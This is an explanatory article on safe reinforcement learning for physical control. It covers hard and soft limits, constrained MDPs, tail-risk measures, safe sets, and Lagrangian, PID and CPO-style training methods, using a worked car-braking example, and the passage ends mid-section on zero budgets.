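# Safe reinforcement learning for physical control: hard and soft limits, cautious exploration and return to a baseline policy

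## What a learning controller, a limit and a baseline policy are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take. The program tries an action, observes what happens, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its choices to increase its total score over time. Engineers use it for physical control, which means steering a machine or process by repeatedly measuring its condition and responding to each measurement. Control engineers call the machine or process the *plant*, whether it is a power grid, a drone or a patient on an insulin pump. A controller that learns can outperform one that an engineer tuned by hand, because it can exploit behaviour of the plant that nobody wrote into a model. But it makes mistakes while learning, and on a physical plant these can wreck equipment or hurt someone. Safe reinforcement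 learning is a set of methods for keeping those mistakes within stated limits.

### The learning loop

At each time step, the controller receives the *state*, a set of measurements of the plant's current situation, and picks an *action*. The plant responds, and the controller receives the next state and a *reward*, a number for how good the immediate result was. The cycle then repeats. An *episode* is the sequence of steps from a starting state to an end, such as a completed trip or a crash.

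A controller's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) treats a policy as the same object as the feedback controller of classical engineering, which is a map from the measured state to the control input. An engineer typically derives this map from equations for the plant, whereas a reinforcement learner usually represents it with a neural network and adjusts the network's weights as experience comes in.

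The learner's aim is a high *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones discounted. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an open textbook, writes it as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0 only the next reward counts; with γ close to 1 the distant future weighs almost as much as the present. The distinction between reward and return matters whenever a good action looks bad at first. Bista's example is a drone that provides network coverage. Hovering over a dense crowd of users earns the most right now, but the battery is low, and flying off to recharge earns less now and more over the mission.

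A *value function* gives the expected return, either from a state or from a state and a particular first action. With a correct value function of the second kind, the controller could control the system well by taking the action with the highest value in every state. In practice it has only an estimate built from the trials so far, which it improves through *exploration*, sometimes taking an action other than the one that currently looks best. In the simplest scheme, ε-greedy, the controller picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimated value.

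### A car and a standing obstacle

A car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle in its lane. It can brake at 5 m/s², and its controller picks an action every 0.5 s. Braking to a stop takes 4 s at an average speed of 10 m/s, so the car travels 40 m. In general, the stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is the initial speed and b is the braking rate.

The car has two limits. A *hard limit* is a condition that the controller must not break at any step, and here it is that the car never hits the obstacle. A *soft limit* is a condition that the controller may break at a price or within a stated budget. For the car it concerns the time gap, the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed, which may fall below 2 s in at most 5% of steps. To keep track, the controller receives a second number beside the reward, the *cost*: 1 for every step with a time gap below 2 s and 0 for every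 other step. The soft limit then requires an average cost of at most 0.05. (Researchers usually write such budgets as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP.)

At 20 m/s, a time gap of 2 s also happens to equal 40 m, but the two limits differ as soon as the car slows down. The table shows two full stops, one in which the car starts to brake 40 m from the obstacle and one in which it starts at 50 m.

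| Time since braking began | Speed | Distance left (from 40 m) | Time gap | Distance left (from 50 m) | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 20.0 m/s | 40.0 m | 2.00 s | 50.0 m | 2.50 s |
| 0.5 s | 17.5 m/s | 30.6 m | 1.75 s | 40.6 m | 2.32 s |
| 1.0 s | 15.0 m/s | 22.5 m | 1.50 s | 32.5 m | 2.17 s |
| 1.5 s | 12.5 m/s | 15.6 m | 1.25 s | 25.6 m | 2.05 s |
| 2.0 s | 10.0 m/s | 10.0 m | 1.00 s | 20.0 m | 2.00 s |
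| 2.5 s | 7.5 m/s | 5.6 m | 0.75 s | 15.6 m | 2.08 s |
| 3.0 s | 5.0 m/s | 2.5 m | 0.50 s | 12.5 m | 2.50 s |
| 3.5 s | 2.5 m/s | 0.6 m | 0.25 s | 10.6 m | 4.25 s |
| 4.0 s | 0 | 0 | – | 10.0 m | – |

If the car starts braking at 50 m, it stops 10 m short and its time gap never falls below 2 s. If it starts at 40 m, it just avoids the collision and spends seven steps below 2 s. Those seven steps are 5% of the 140 in a 70-second drive, so one late stop uses up the drive's whole allowance. At 20 m/s, the car covers the 10 m between the two braking points in a single step. These results assume exact measurements and brakes that act instantly, which real cars do not have.

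A *baseline policy* is the known-safe controller that the learner starts from or hands control back to. The Simplex architecture uses the same idea, pairing an unverified controller with a verified one. Machine-learning papers often use "baseline" differently, to mean any method they compare against. The car's baseline policy is to brake. A car that always brakes gets nowhere, and braking protects the car only if it begins in time, which at 20 m/s means before the distance has shrunk to 39 m.

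### Why trial and error conflicts with safety

Suppose the reward is the number of metres covered in each step, and the car is 45 m from the obstacle. Braking earns 9.4 in the next step and brings the car to rest 5 m short of the obstacle. Holding the speed earns 10 but leaves the car 35 m away with a stopping distance of 40 m, so even full braking from then on ends in a collision at about 7 m/s. The collision comes roughly three seconds after the action that made it unavoidable, and that action had the higher immediate reward. A learner that starts without knowledge of brakes or obstacles cannot know this in advance. It finds out by holding the speed and hitting the obstacle, probably many times, because it also has to work out which of its last several actions caused the collision.

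Exploration remains dangerous after the learner has found the right action. With ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1 and a choice between braking and holding speed, the controller picks the wrong action at 45 m in 5% of cases. This decision alone causes about fifty collisions in a thousand approaches.

Schoellig and colleagues trained a standard algorithm to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart. They note that performance fluctuates strongly during training and can get worse for a while, partly because the algorithm takes random actions. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) describes significant safety violations during training as a problem with many reinforcement learning methods, especially when the learner explores new states or actions.

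The number of trials needed makes this worse. For small problems whose states can be listed, the same paper proves that on the order of S·A·H³/ε² learning episodes suffice (ignoring logarithmic factors), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode, and ε now the error tolerated in both return and cost. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the number of episodes. Neural networks on harder tasks also need a lot of data. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) gave every training run 500 million steps in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots. At the car's two decisions per second, that would take almost eight years of nonstop driving.

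A second, less obvious difficulty is that the learner's own estimates tend to draw it towards actions it knows little about. Many algorithms revise the value of an action by adding the reward it earned to the discounted value of the action with the highest estimate in the next state. The highest of many uncertain estimates is usually too high. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and a coin toss decides whether the estimate for each is +1 or −1. The highest estimate is then +1 unless all ten tosses give −1, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

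*SMAC* (2026) describes how the inflated estimate then enters the learning target for the previous step and makes that target too high as well, and the policy moves towards a bad action that the data never contained. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to approximation error on unfamiliar actions, and uses a simple fitted line to show how estimates approach the truth as observations accumulate. Both papers deal with learning from stored data, where the problem is worst. If every driver in the car's data braked at 60 m or earlier, the data contain plenty of steps in which holding the speed earned 10 and nothing bad followed, but none in which it led to a crash. The network extrapolates from those harmless steps to estimate the value of holding the speed at 45 m.

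A learner that can act corrects such an error by trying the overrated action, getting a poor result and lowering its estimate. In a simulator this uses only computing time, but on the road the poor result can be a collision.

### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

A learner passes through a sequence of policies, π₁, π₂ and so on, ending with the finished policy π_N. Write J(π) for the expected total cost of a policy and d for the budget. Safety of the finished policy requires J(π_N) ≤ d, while safety during training requires J(π_n) ≤ d for every n from 1 to N, including the early policies that have learned almost nothing. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) covers safety during training, where a learner may perform poorly for a while but must stay safe in all episodes. Because the paper's limit is on expected cost, a policy with a budget above zero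 can satisfy it in every episode and still commit individual violations, so it would not be enough, as it stands, for the car's hard limit.

The two kinds of safety can diverge widely, as Tomilin and colleagues found when they tracked four methods throughout training, all designed to respect a cost budget. On a task in which a simulated humanoid must move forward below a speed limit, three of the four exceeded the budget during training, one of them by more than the entire budget when averaged over the run. All four were within the budget at the end, so a table of final results would show four safe methods. The one that had stayed within the budget throughout barely learned the task. On two navigation tasks, every method noticeably exceeded the budget. The researchers attribute this to the conflict described above, that the learner has to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid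 it.

Learners without any safety mechanism show a milder version of the same thing. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a standard algorithm's running total of violations levels off as training goes on. The algorithm learns to avoid most violations, but only after committing some early in training.

"The finished policy is safe" can mean that the policy respects the limit on average over the situations it meets, or that it does so in every individual state. Methods that build safety in during training usually deliver the first kind of safety, but according to *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026), they do not ensure the second once the policy is deployed. Respecting the limit on average may be enough for a comfort band, but it is not enough for the car, since a policy that stops in time on 999 approaches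 out of 1,000 has still broken the hard limit.

### Learning on the plant, in a simulator or from stored data

When a controller learns on the plant itself, every exploratory action puts the plant at risk, so the main problem is safety during training. In a simulator, crashes do no physical damage, and training can be fast. Tomilin and colleagues report 13 minutes for one run of 500 million steps on a single graphics processor. The open question is then whether the finished policy behaves on the plant as it did in the simulation.

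A policy that is safe in simulation may not be safe on the real car. Suppose the simulated car, travelling at 20 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and the policy learns to start braking 42 m from an obstacle, which leaves 2 m to spare. On a wet road the real car brakes at only 4 m/s², so it needs 50 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 8 m/s. A common remedy is to vary the simulator's properties during training so that the policy has to cope with a range of brakes and roads. This helps, though Schoellig and colleagues caution that it is hard to characterise in advance how much performance the policy gives up for this robustness.

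Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored data, also does not use the plant during training. It suits hospitals and power companies, which have records but cannot experiment freely. However, the finished policy may lead the plant into situations the records barely cover, where the inflated estimates occur. Some researchers combine the approaches. Wendl and colleagues obtain a cautious policy from stored data or a simulator, let the learner continue training on the real system, and return control to the cautious policy whenever the predicted cost comes too close to the budget.

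Many papers establish only one of these kinds of safety, and readers can rarely tell which from the word "safe" in a title. Meeting a budget at the end of a simulated run gives no assurance that a policy can learn safely on a real plant, and even a trouble-free training run on one plant is only limited evidence about the next. Model-free reinforcement learning, which builds no model of the plant, offers neither kind of safety by default. Schoellig and colleagues list its closed-loop guarantees as "none intrinsic".

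To make such a controller safe, engineers first write down the limits. They then train the policy within those limits, add an action filter that checks each proposed action before it reaches the plant, reduce exploration where the risk is high, and set up the fallback to the baseline policy. After that, they need evidence that the whole system stays within its limits, first from proofs and simulations and then from the plant itself.

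## Writing down the hard and soft limits

An instruction such as "keep a safe distance" doesn't specify which quantity the controller should monitor or how much violation is acceptable. Researchers define acceptable violation in several ways, and two policies that look equally safe under one definition can differ a hundredfold under another.

### A budget for the average

The most common form, the CMDP, puts a budget on the expected total cost. Write cₜ for the cost in step t and C for the sum of these costs over an episode. With G for the return and d for the budget, as before, the learner has to

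maximise E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over all the episodes a policy can produce. The car's allowance of seven steps with a short time gap in a 140-step drive corresponds to d = 7. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as minimising delays while maximising throughput.

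Limits on expected cost are popular because they are convenient. As Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected return, so a learner can estimate both with the same tools. Many papers therefore discount later costs as they do later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 100 steps into a drive counts only 0.37 times as much as one at the start, which makes little sense for a budget meant to cap the number of violations. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) instead limits the undiscounted sum of costs and uses the discounted sum only to aid learning.

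### What an average hides

Suppose a drive lasts 5,000 steps (about 42 minutes) and the budget is 25. A steady policy lets the time gap fall below 2 s in 25 steps of every drive. An erratic policy keeps the gap at 2 s or more in 99 drives out of 100, but lets it fall below 2 s for 2,500 steps, nearly 21 minutes, in the remaining one. Both have an expected cost of 25, so both meet the budget.

| Measure | Formula | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
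|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[C] | 25 | 25 |
| Chance of any violation | P(C > 0) | 100% | 1% |
| Chance of exceeding the budget | P(C > 25) | 0% | 1% |
| Average of the worst tenth of drives | CVaR₀.₁(C) | 25 | 250 |
| Average of the worst hundredth | CVaR₀.₀₁(C) | 25 | 2,500 |
| Expected excess over the budget | E[max(C − 25, 0)] | 0 | 24.75 |

The erratic policy does not look worse on every measure, and the right measure depends on how the harm grows with the number of violations. If the cost counted collisions instead of short time gaps, most people would prefer the erratic policy, because 99 drives in 100 would end without a collision. A moment of tailgating is usually harmless, but 21 minutes of it is not, so the steady policy is better here. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) point out that the best solution of a CMDP can even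 mix frequent overcaution with rare catastrophe, since the overcautious episodes bring the average cost down.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst episodes. For a chosen share α,

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

where q(u) is the total cost that a share u of episodes do not exceed. With 100 episodes and α = 0.1, this amounts to sorting them by cost and averaging the ten worst. The erratic policy's ten worst contain one drive at 2,500 and nine at 0, which gives 250. Both *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) replace the limit on expected cost with one on CVaR. The notation varies, and some papers write 0.9 where others write 0.1 for the same worst tenth.

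A value-at-risk limit caps the probability of exceeding the budget, P(C > d) ≤ δ, and treats 26 violations the same as 2,500. Rare violations make this probability hard to estimate, and CVaR has the same problem. If one episode in a thousand exceeds the budget, about nine in ten batches of 100 episodes contain no such episode. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a value-at-risk limit with an estimator that remains stable when violations are rare. The method is named after Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large total using only the mean and variance. This bound can be very cautious. For the erratic policy, it gives an upper bound of 92% on the chance of 100 or more violations, when the true chance is 1%.

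### Limits on any violation at all

A *joint chance constraint* caps the probability that an episode contains even one violation:

P(the plant enters an unsafe state at any step) ≤ δ

When a limit applies to the chance of a violation at any step, small risks at each step add up. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of violation, the chance of at least one violation over 140 steps is 13%. Wachi and colleagues describe this kind of limit as hard to optimise directly, but a budget on the expected number of unsafe steps can replace it, because the chance of at least one unsafe step is never larger than that number. Keeping the expected number below 0.01 therefore keeps the chance below 1%. However, a low chance of violation does not guarantee a low expected number. The erratic policy has a 1% chance of any violation but an expected 25 unsafe steps.

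A limit at every step takes the form g(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ 0 for all t, where sₜ is the state, aₜ is the action and g is a quantity such as the minimum allowed distance minus the actual distance. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, stress that a CMDP budget is weaker than this. But a limit at every step can still apply only to an average. One version in the survey by Wachi and colleagues requires only that E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ, meaning that the expected cost at step t stays within that step's limit dₜ. The erratic policy's expected cost at any given step is at most 0.01, because 99 drives in 100 are fine at that moment.

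The strictest form requires zero violations with probability one, P(C = 0) = 1. A milder form allows violations up to a budget d that no episode may exceed, P(C ≤ d) = 1. The controller can treat this as a limit at every step if it tracks the remaining budget. Once the car has used all seven steps it is allowed below 2 s in a 140-step drive, the time gap is in effect a hard limit for the rest of the drive.

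Strict forms usually reduce reward somewhat, as Wachi and colleagues note, but tend to have stronger guarantees. In their 2024 list, only one of the methods that learn by interaction under an expected-cost budget guarantees safety during training, compared with seven of the eight methods for a fixed limit at every step with probability one. These guarantees depend on assumptions, though. Bouvier (2024) observes in the post *Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that methods for hard limits often require a precise model of the robot's dynamics, which reinforcement learners typically lack.

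### How bad the worst episodes are

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how much worse the worst episodes are than the average suggests. They ran policies from five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. Each policy ran for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, with a budget of 25 per episode. The worst tenth of episodes averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. All but one of the nine combinations of algorithm and task also exceeded the budget when averaged over all episodes. The exception averaged 19 overall but 139 in its worst tenth, and its return was 2.9 on a task where three other algorithms had returns of about 25.

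Stricter limits did not help on these tasks. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds in 38 training runs, and return collapsed before the tail came within the budget. On simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit, several methods met the tail limit and kept a high return. Lowering the budget for the average also worked there, in a comparison with one run per setting. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a policy can control its tail only where it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. They acknowledge that all the successes were in locomotion and all the failures in navigation, so some other difference between the two groups of tasks could be responsible.

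Moghimi and Ávila Pires had more success with navigation. They penalised only the cost above the budget, and on a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, the expected excess was almost zero for a relatively small loss of return. A version that limited only the average cost sometimes incurred more than twice the budget. A small expected excess also limits CVaR₀.₁, the average cost over the worst tenth of outcomes, which is at most the budget plus ten times the expected excess. With a budget of 25 and an expected excess of 1, that average would be at most 35. Tetteh and Fleming did not test this task, so the results do not contradict each other outright, but their failures may be due as much to the methods they tried as to navigation itself.

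### Staying where the car can still stop

A hard limit on the state also has to account for failures that have not happened yet but can no longer be avoided. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) states that avoiding failure one step at a time is insufficient because a plant can enter states where failure is already inevitable. The car that held its speed until it was 35 m from the obstacle was in such a state before it hit anything.

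The controller therefore has to remain in the *safe set*, the states from which some available policy can keep every hard limit from then on. The car is in its safe set while its distance x to the obstacle is at least its stopping distance at speed v:

x ≥ v²/10

The boundary is at 10 m when the car is moving at 10 m/s, 40 m at 20 m/s and 90 m at 30 m/s. The controller has to react before the car reaches this boundary. At 20 m/s, the car may hold its speed for another step only if it is at least 50 m away, because it travels 10 m during that step.

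Other names for the safe set are *viability kernel* and *maximum feasible region*. When chance affects the plant, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) requires that some policy can avoid failure with probability one. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) instead use "safe set" for all states that currently meet the limit, including that of the doomed car at 35 m.

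Being in the safe set helps only if the controller's policy is good enough to stay there. A policy that never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it hits an obstacle 60 m away even though a policy that brakes harder could stop in time. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a simulated emergency-braking task. After 50 training steps, the policy still drives into states from which a violation is inevitable, but after 10,000 it avoids them.

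Looking only a few steps ahead does not guarantee that a controller stays in the safe set. Yang and colleagues also tested model predictive control (MPC), which chooses each action by optimising a short forecast. With a five-step forecast and no extra condition on its last state, the controller detected the danger too late. The same can happen to the car. If it starts braking at 38 m, a five-step forecast ends with the car 3.6 m from the obstacle at 7.5 m/s. The forecast contains no collision, but the car still needs 5.6 m to stop. Requiring the forecast to end inside the safe set prevents this error, and an action filter can apply the same test to actions a learner proposes.

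A warning zone is simpler. In the robot-navigation paper that limits the plain sum of costs, the robot incurs a cost as soon as it comes within a danger distance, which is larger than the collision distance. This gives the learner a signal before it hits anything. But a fixed distance cannot replace the safe set, because a warning at 30 m that is early at 5 m/s is too late at 20 m/s.

### Sorting the limits

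Designers can sort the limits of a new plant by working through four questions.

1. *Is a single violation irreversible?* If so, the limit is hard. If the plant can recover, a soft limit may be enough. In *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, a master's thesis, Chen and Nan (2026) treat a robot's collisions as hard because the consequences are typically irreversible, and its closeness to an obstacle as soft.
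2. *Can the controller measure the quantity in time?* A sensor that reports the distance half a second late lets the car travel 10 m before it can react, which moves the boundary at 20 m/s from 40 m to 50 m. A measurement error of 2 m moves it to 52 m. Chen and Nan tested only in simulation and left sensing delay out.
3. *Can the plant meet all the limits together?* Suppose passenger comfort restricts braking to 3 m/s². At 20 m/s the car then needs 67 m to stop. If an obstacle comes into view at 50 m, the car can avoid it or keep its passengers comfortable, but not both.
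4. *Which limit yields if it cannot?* Here comfort does. Chen and Nan impose a strict order, in which no reduction in soft cost can justify more time in collision. Control engineers often use a *slack variable*, an amount by which the controller may miss a condition at a price. Kushwaha and Biron describe adding slack to the condition that steers the plant towards its target, so that progress yields when it conflicts with other requirements.

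The order should also cover cases in which the car cannot keep a hard limit. If a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead, the car cannot stop in time from 20 m/s, but full braking halves the impact speed.

### Common mistakes

A common mistake is to replace a hard limit with a penalty in the reward. Suppose late braking saves time worth 100 points per approach and causes a collision in one approach out of 1,000. A penalty of 50,000 points per collision then lowers the reward by an average of 50 points per approach, so the learner still gains more than it loses by braking late. The penalty has to exceed 100,000 points to make late braking a net loss. If the chance of a collision is one in 10,000, it has to exceed a million, and the designer rarely knows the chance in advance. Bouvier puts reward penalties at the lowest of three levels of safety because they encourage compliance without guaranteeing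 it. He puts CMDPs at the same level.

Another mistake is to give a catastrophic event a positive budget. With a cost of 1 per collision, a budget of 0.01 per drive permits an average of ten collisions in 1,000 drives, and a learner that gets more reward for driving faster has an incentive to use that allowance. The budget should be zero. Since cost is never negative, its average can be exactly zero only if violations have probability zero, so in theory a zero budget is as strict as the strictest form. In practice, the learner estimates the average from a finite number of drives, and even if none of them includes a collision, the probability of one could still be slightly above zero.

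A limit may also refer to something no sensor reports. In fog that restricts the car's view to 30 m, "never hit an obstacle" concerns obstacles that the car cannot yet see. The designer can instead limit the car's own speed, which it does measure. The distance it travels in one step before reacting, plus its stopping distance, must fit within the view:

0.5v + v²/10 ≤ 30

This gives a top speed of 15 m/s, or 54 km/h, assuming the brakes work as expected. On a wet road, the car may be unable to measure how well they work either.

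### Where a soft limit is the better choice

A car with a hard limit on its time gap could not drive in ordinary traffic, so not every limit can be hard, although that would be simpler. Suppose another car, also travelling at 20 m/s, cuts in 30 m ahead. The time gap immediately drops to 1.5 s, and the controller could have prevented this only by not driving at all. Under a soft limit, it brakes briefly to 18 m/s and restores the 2 s gap. The gap is too short for seven steps, which is exactly the number allowed in a 140-step drive. A controller that treated the limit as hard might brake as sharply as it could, which is dangerous if someone is following closely.

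A soft limit also lets the operator decide how much performance to give up for a larger safety margin. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained a policy that takes the budget as an input, so the operator can change it without retraining. On the car-to-goal task, return rose as they raised the budget, and the resulting curve shows how much performance the policy gains for each additional violation. An operator can reasonably choose a point on that curve for a comfort band or a short time gap.

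## Training a policy with a budget for violations

A fixed penalty for violations works only if the designer chooses the right size, and there may be little room for error. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, tried several sizes on safety tasks built in the video game Doom. In one task, the player earns points for collecting health items, and each poisonous item adds 1 to the cost. With a penalty of 1 point per poisonous item, the player picked up about six per episode and had a return of 18. With a penalty of 2 points, both the cost and the return fell almost to zero, which means the player was collecting almost nothing.

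A budget is easier to choose than a penalty because the designer can state the requirement directly, such as allowing a short time gap in at most 5% of steps. Given a budget, some training methods for CMDPs search for the penalty that matches it, and others restrict each change to the policy so that predicted violations stay within the budget.

### Searching for the right price

The Lagrangian method combines return and cost in a single score:

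L = E[G] − λ(E[C] − d), with λ ≥ 0

The *Lagrange multiplier* λ is an adjustable weight on cost. The learner changes the policy to raise L and changes the multiplier to lower it, which enforces the budget. While the policy is over budget, the term in brackets is positive and raising the multiplier can lower L without limit, so no policy that stays over budget can keep a high L for long. While the policy is under budget, the term is negative and L is lowest when the multiplier is zero, which leaves only the return. The two adjustments balance when the policy's cost equals the budget, or when the multiplier is zero because the best policy stays under budget anyway.

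The multiplier therefore changes in proportion to the excess cost:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d))

where Ĉ is the measured cost and η is a step size. For the car, let Ĉ be the share of steps with a time gap below 2 s, with a budget of 0.05 and a step size of 10. The multiplier starts at 0. If the first batch of drives has a share of 0.20, the multiplier rises to 10 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.5. If the share then falls to 0.12, the multiplier rises again, to 2.2. A third batch at 0.04 is just within the budget and brings it down to 2.1.

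If the reward is the number of metres covered, a multiplier of 2.1 means that a short time gap reduces the car's reward by 2.1 m per step. The reward for a step at 20 m/s then falls from 10 to 7.9, the same as for a step at 15.8 m/s with a proper gap. The method is popular because the learner can maximise this adjusted reward with almost any standard algorithm. Two common versions, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, use proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which both limit how much the policy can change in one update. PPO does so by giving no credit for changing an action's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%.

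### A price that lags behind

The multiplier adds up past violations, so it rises slowly when new ones occur and falls slowly afterwards. Suppose the car would exactly meet its budget with a multiplier of 1.5. The table continues the example with invented shares and the multiplier calculated from them using the rule above.

| Update | Measured share | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
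| 2 | 0.12 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 1.9 |

At the third update, the car is within its budget, but the multiplier is still well above 1.5, so the policy keeps becoming more cautious. By the time the multiplier has come down, the policy is giving up reward unnecessarily. The multiplier then falls too far, the policy becomes less cautious, and at the seventh update the car exceeds its budget again after four updates within it. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, attribute such oscillations to the delay in the multiplier.

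Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed a remedy in 2020 that control engineers have long used for temperatures and speeds, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Writing e for the excess Ĉ − d, Σe for the sum of all excesses so far and Δe for the change since the last measurement, its general form is

λ = max(0, K_P·e + K_I·Σe + K_D·Δe)

The ordinary multiplier rule uses essentially only the middle term, with K_I as its step size. The first term responds to the current excess and disappears when the excess does. If its gain and K_I are both 10, the first batch of drives would set the multiplier to 3.0 instead of 1.5. The last term responds to the trend. When the share rises from 0.00 to 0.03 at the sixth update, a gain of 10 adds 0.3 to the multiplier, even though the car is still within its budget.

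How well this works seems to depend on the task. On the easiest level of each of the six HASARD tasks, the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian had a higher return and a lower cost than the plain version. Tomilin and colleagues report that the plain version's multiplier fluctuated too much for it to meet the budget consistently. They also mapped where the player went during training on the health-item task, and the PID version went through stages similar to the car's. It first learned a risky strategy with a high return, then hardly moved, and only later found a route that was both safe and rewarding.

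Belouadah and colleagues compared the two versions on Safety Gymnasium, an extension by other researchers of the Safety Gym benchmark that OpenAI introduced in 2019. In its navigation tasks, a robot has to reach a goal, push a box or drive in circles while avoiding hazards. Its velocity tasks reward simulated walkers and swimmers for moving forward and count a violation when they exceed a speed limit. The PID version did at least as well as the plain one on the velocity tasks, but on a navigation task called Point Goal its return was 6.4, compared with 21.8 for the plain version, possibly because a PID controller has three gains to tune and gains that suit one task may not suit another.

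### Restricting each update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel published in 2017, predicts the new policy's violations before each update and rules out changes that it predicts would exceed the budget. This differs from methods that raise a penalty after violations occur.

Such a forecast is reliable only for small changes, so CPO searches within a *trust region*, a set of policies that behave much like the current one. It measures the difference between policies with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical policies and grows as their action probabilities become more different. With a KL limit of 0.01, a policy that brakes 50% of the time in every state can increase that to about 57% in one update.

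Within the trust region, CPO treats return and cost as if they changed along straight lines. Let Δ be the change in the network's weights, g_r and g_c the slopes of return and cost, and F a matrix that translates a change in weights into a change in behaviour. CPO then has to

maximise g_r·Δ subject to Ĉ + g_c·Δ ≤ d and ½ΔᵀFΔ ≤ δ

where δ is the size of the trust region. As a simple case, suppose the car's policy has one adjustable number, the distance at which it starts to brake. Each extra metre lowers the share of short time gaps by 0.01 and also costs some reward, and the trust region allows a change of 2 m.

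- At a share of 0.03, the car has budget to spare. CPO shortens the braking distance by the full 2 m, which raises the share to 0.05.
- At 0.06, CPO adds 1 m, just enough to return to 0.05.
- At 0.12, the car would need 7 m more, but the trust region allows only 2 m. CPO then makes a *recovery step*, which reduces the cost as far as the trust region allows and ignores the reward. It takes three such steps to reach 0.06 and one ordinary update to reach the budget.

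CPO can exceed the budget because its straight-line forecast is an approximation and the learner estimates the slopes from a limited number of episodes. In the Safety Gymnasium tests by Belouadah and colleagues, it ended training above the budget of 25 on at least four of nine tasks, once with an average cost of 33.

### Reacting sooner

Two recent methods address the delay in the multiplier more directly. CSPO keeps the multiplier but adds a penalty while the policy is over budget. The size of the penalty depends on the smallest change to the policy that would bring the forecast cost back to the budget. If the excess is g and the slope of the cost is ∇g, the length of this change is g/‖∇g‖. The car's share of 0.12 is 0.07 over budget. If each extra metre of braking distance lowers the share by 0.01, the smallest correction is 7 m. If each metre lowers it by 0.07, the smallest correction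 is 1 m, and a correction of 7 m would badly overshoot.

CSPO aims for only a fraction of this distance in each update because its measurements are noisy. The extra penalty disappears once the policy is within the budget, so it does not change which policy is best. Belouadah and colleagues report that CSPO had the highest return among the methods that met the budget on each of the four navigation tasks they tried. On HalfCheetah, one of the velocity tasks, at least three other methods stayed within the budget and had returns 37% to 43% higher than CSPO's. CSPO still exceeded the budget at times during training. On the three velocity tasks for which the researchers broke down its recovery times, it took an average of two to seven rounds of training to get back within the budget.

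Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, start charging before the policy reaches the limit. Their penalty is a logarithmic barrier, a function that rises ever more steeply as the remaining budget shrinks. It implies a price of

λ = 1/(τ·m)

where m is the unspent part of the budget and τ is a constant. The price stops rising at τ, which it reaches when m has shrunk to 1/τ². With τ = 10 and a budget of 0.05, the car pays a price of 2 when it has no short time gaps at all. The price is 5 at a share of 0.03 and 10 at a share of 0.04, and it stays at 10 from there on. Since the price depends only on the current policy, it does not have to build up over several updates.

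The barrier still penalizes cost when the policy is well within the budget, which may make the policy too cautious. A larger τ reduces this effect but makes the penalty rise more abruptly near the limit. The method also gives the learner a small extra reward for trying cost-reducing actions near the boundary. On four velocity tasks, Yang and colleagues report average costs below the budget every time and a higher return than TRPO-Lagrangian. The results also varied much less between runs. On HalfCheetah, the 95% interval for the cost was ±16, compared with ±294 for TRPO-Lagrangian. However, the budgets were generous, at half the cost of a robot trained without a limit.

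### Setting the budget to zero

A hard limit calls for a budget of zero, and all of these methods then lose part of what makes them work. With d = 0, the multiplier rule becomes

λ ← λ + ηĈ

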